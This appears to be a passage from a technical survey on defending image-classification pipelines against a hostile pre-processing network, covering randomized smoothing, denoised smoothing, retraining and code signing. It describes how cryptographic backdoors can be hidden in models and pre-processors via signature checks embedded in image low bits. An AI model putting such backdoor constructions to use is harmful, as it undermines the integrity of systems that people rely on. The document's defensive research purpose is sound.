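Noise is more useful as part of the system than as an inspection. Randomized smoothing, which Mehra and colleagues weakened by poisoning the training data, can also go around a pipeline with an untrusted G. Each noisy copy of the picture then passes through both G and F, and the system returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P[F(G(x + η)) = c],

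where every value of η follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The certified radius is still (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), but p_A and p_B are now the probabilities of the pipeline's two most common labels. For example, with σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.

The guarantee holds whatever G does, provided that G is a fixed function. The noise turns x into a cloud of possible pictures, and x + δ into the same cloud shifted by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap so much that most noisy pictures could have come from either. G and F can only assign labels to these pictures. They can't move the clouds apart, because the noise enters before G does. Even if they assign the labels in the worst possible way, the share of copies with the top label falls no lower than

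Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

and the runner-up's share rises no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, both reach 50% when δ has a length of 0.32, so any shorter perturbation leaves the winner in place.

That radius would cover the perturbations in Hu and colleagues' main experiment, which had an L2 size of at most about 0.22. With σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.22 requires a majority of about 81%.

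Amplification makes such a majority much harder to reach. In the two-pixel example, F alone labels about 97.7% of the noisy copies of (0.5, 0) as "light", which gives a radius of 0.5. With a gain of 40, G turns the noise in the second pixel into noise with a standard deviation of 10 in the pixel that F reads. The majority shrinks to 52% and the radius to 0.0125, the size of the smallest successful perturbation. An operator who saw such narrow majorities on ordinary pictures would know something was wrong.

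If G ignored random noise, it would produce clear majorities, but the attack would fail against the smoothed system. The attacker's perturbation would be mixed with noise and could not change the result if it were shorter than the certified radius. The hostile designer can therefore lower the system's accuracy or its certified radius, but cannot give it a large radius and still fool it with tiny perturbations.

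The guarantee has several conditions:

- The operator has to add the noise before the picture reaches G. This is impossible if G is hidden inside the camera.
- G has to process each copy separately. If it could combine the copies, it could average out the noise and recover the attacker's picture.
- G must not change afterwards. A certificate computed with ATNet off says nothing about the system with ATNet on.
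- The guarantee covers stability, not correctness. A pre-processor that turned every picture into a cat would earn a very large radius.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) had already used a pre-processing network to defend an unmodified classifier. The defense adds noise to the input, and ordinary classifiers perform poorly on noisy images, so a trained denoiser processes each image first. The robustness certificate applies to the denoiser and classifier together. The researchers also used the method with commercial image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without access to their internal workings.

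Smoothing reduced accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-10, without a denoiser, the smoothed classifier labeled only 10% of clean images correctly, no better than guessing. With a denoiser trained through the classifier, it labeled 72% correctly, and 56% were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.25. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures at that radius were 67% and 50%. Salman and colleagues trained their denoisers to help the classifier, so a denoiser that amplifies adversarial perturbations would probably do worse.

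The other drawback is the amount of computation. The system can't calculate p_A and p_B exactly, so it estimates them from many noisy copies of the picture and uses cautious bounds. It needs more copies when the majority is narrow. To establish with 99.9% confidence that a 52% majority was not just chance, it would need to run the pipeline roughly 6,000 times for a single picture.

Sutton and colleagues argue that certification by random noise is inefficient because finding one misclassification near a vulnerable picture can take exponentially many samples. This is a strong objection to using noise to search for adversarial examples, but a weaker one to smoothing, which doesn't have to find them. With smoothing, F∘G may still misclassify some pictures near x, as long as they are too rare to change the majority vote.

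### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The pipeline test works against ATNet because a search using ordinary gradients can find its weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can hide a weakness from such a search by using a secret key.

The construction relies on digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Producing a valid signature without the secret key is practically impossible. The attacker adds a program that checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the program changes the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the classifier works normally.

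In their example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company can later sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different final digits in the requested amount. The bank could test millions of applications without seeing anything unusual, because almost no input contains a valid signature by chance.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can find an input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe. Seeing several inputs that exploit the weakness doesn't enable someone to make a new one. But anyone who reads the program can see the signature check, though they can't work out how to pass it.

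The result also applies to pre-processors. A hostile G could check each picture for a hidden signature. If the signature were valid, G would replace the picture with one that F labels as the attacker wants; otherwise, it would pass the picture through unchanged. F∘G would behave exactly like F on every input that an inspector could find, so attacking both would reveal no difference. A common kind of signature has 512 bits, which would fit in the lowest bits of 512 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. About half of those bits would already be correct, so the attacker would change about 256 values by one grey level each. This change would have an L2 size of about 0.063, close to that of the perturbations that the Carlini-Wagner attack found with ATNet in place.

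Ordinary attacks on the pipeline expose ATNet because it has no key, so these results don't show that it is undetectable. A keyed pre-processor also recognises a password rather than amplifying anything. This is similar to how TrojanNet recognises its patches, except that an inspector can't find the password by searching.

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoored networks that can't be distinguished from honest ones, even by someone who can read every weight. Their method works for particular ways of training networks with one hidden layer, and the dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proofs don't cover deep image-processing networks such as ATNet, but they rule out a general test that reliably tells safe networks from backdoored ones.

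Because detection can fail, the researchers suggest adding noise when the system is in use, which is close to randomized smoothing. The system averages the classifier's output over points near the input, so that small changes can't alter the result much. Noise in the lowest bits would also invalidate a simple signature. However, this defense protects only against changes no larger than the noise, and more noise lowers accuracy. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes and use an error-correcting code, which lets the program recover a signature that noise has partly damaged.

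A later paper (2025) by some of the same researchers is about removing backdoors without detecting them first. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites it.

### Replacing, retraining and verifying the pre-processor

The simplest way to remove the weakness is to stop using G, and Hu and colleagues' results with ATNet off show that this works. If G performs a necessary step, such as resizing, the operator can replace it with a simple program from a trusted source. Replacing it with another trained denoiser is riskier, since Zhou and colleagues found that even denoisers trained without malicious intent can make a classifier fragile.

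To remove the weakness, Zhou and colleagues train G against attacks on the whole pipeline while leaving F unchanged. At each step, they look for a perturbation that disrupts the pipeline's internal features, then update G using a loss with two parts. One part keeps G's output close to the clean picture, and the other rewards correct labels and stable features. In front of the robust ResNet-18 in the earlier table, the resulting network had 83.65% clean accuracy and 41.65% accuracy under PGD. The PGD accuracy is far higher than HGD's 7.86% but slightly below the 43.29% that the classifier achieved with no pre-processor, so the training removed most of the added weakness but did not make G a useful defence against PGD.

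The researchers trained new, benign networks this way and did not try to repair one built to add weakness. The method would probably reduce ATNet's gain, because the simulated attacks would use the directions that ATNet amplifies. It would not remove a signature check, because the simulated attacks would never produce a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rebuild any neural network with one extra layer so that its outputs stay the same but further training by gradient descent doesn't change it. A developer who doubts a supplied pre-processor would do better to train a new one from random weights.

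Integrity measures are meant to keep a hostile G out. With signed code, the publisher signs each file and the operator's computer refuses to run a file whose signature doesn't match. This would stop someone from replacing a denoiser after its release if the operator checks the pre-processor's code, weights and settings as well as the classifier. It would not help if the publisher were dishonest or had been hacked before signing, because the signature would prove only that the hostile network was the one the publisher had released.

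Reproducible builds deal with part of this problem. Independent people compile the same public source code and check that they get identical programs, so a hidden change introduced during compilation would show up as a difference. But the harmful part of ATNet is its trained weights, which nobody can check by reading source code. To verify them, someone would have to repeat the training with the same data, software and random numbers, and get the same weights. It also matters who chose the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues' tampering with them shows.

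The table shows which of these measures have direct evidence from an amplifying pre-processor and which remain inferences.

| Measure | Evidence with an amplifying pre-processor | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack F and F∘G, then compare | Direct: Hu and colleagues ran both attacks with ATNet | Misses a network that is off or needs a key |
| Compare labels with and without G | Inferred from their accuracy figures | F has to work without G |
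| Measure G's response to random noise | Inferred from the linear model | A non-linear network can pass |
| Smooth the whole pipeline | Untested, but the proof covers any fixed G | Lower accuracy and many runs per picture |
| Bypass G | Direct: accuracy recovered with ATNet off | G may do necessary work |
| Train G against attacks on the pipeline | Inferred from honest denoisers | Would not remove a keyed backdoor |
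| Signed code and reproducible builds | Inferred from how these measures work | Don't show that trained weights are safe |
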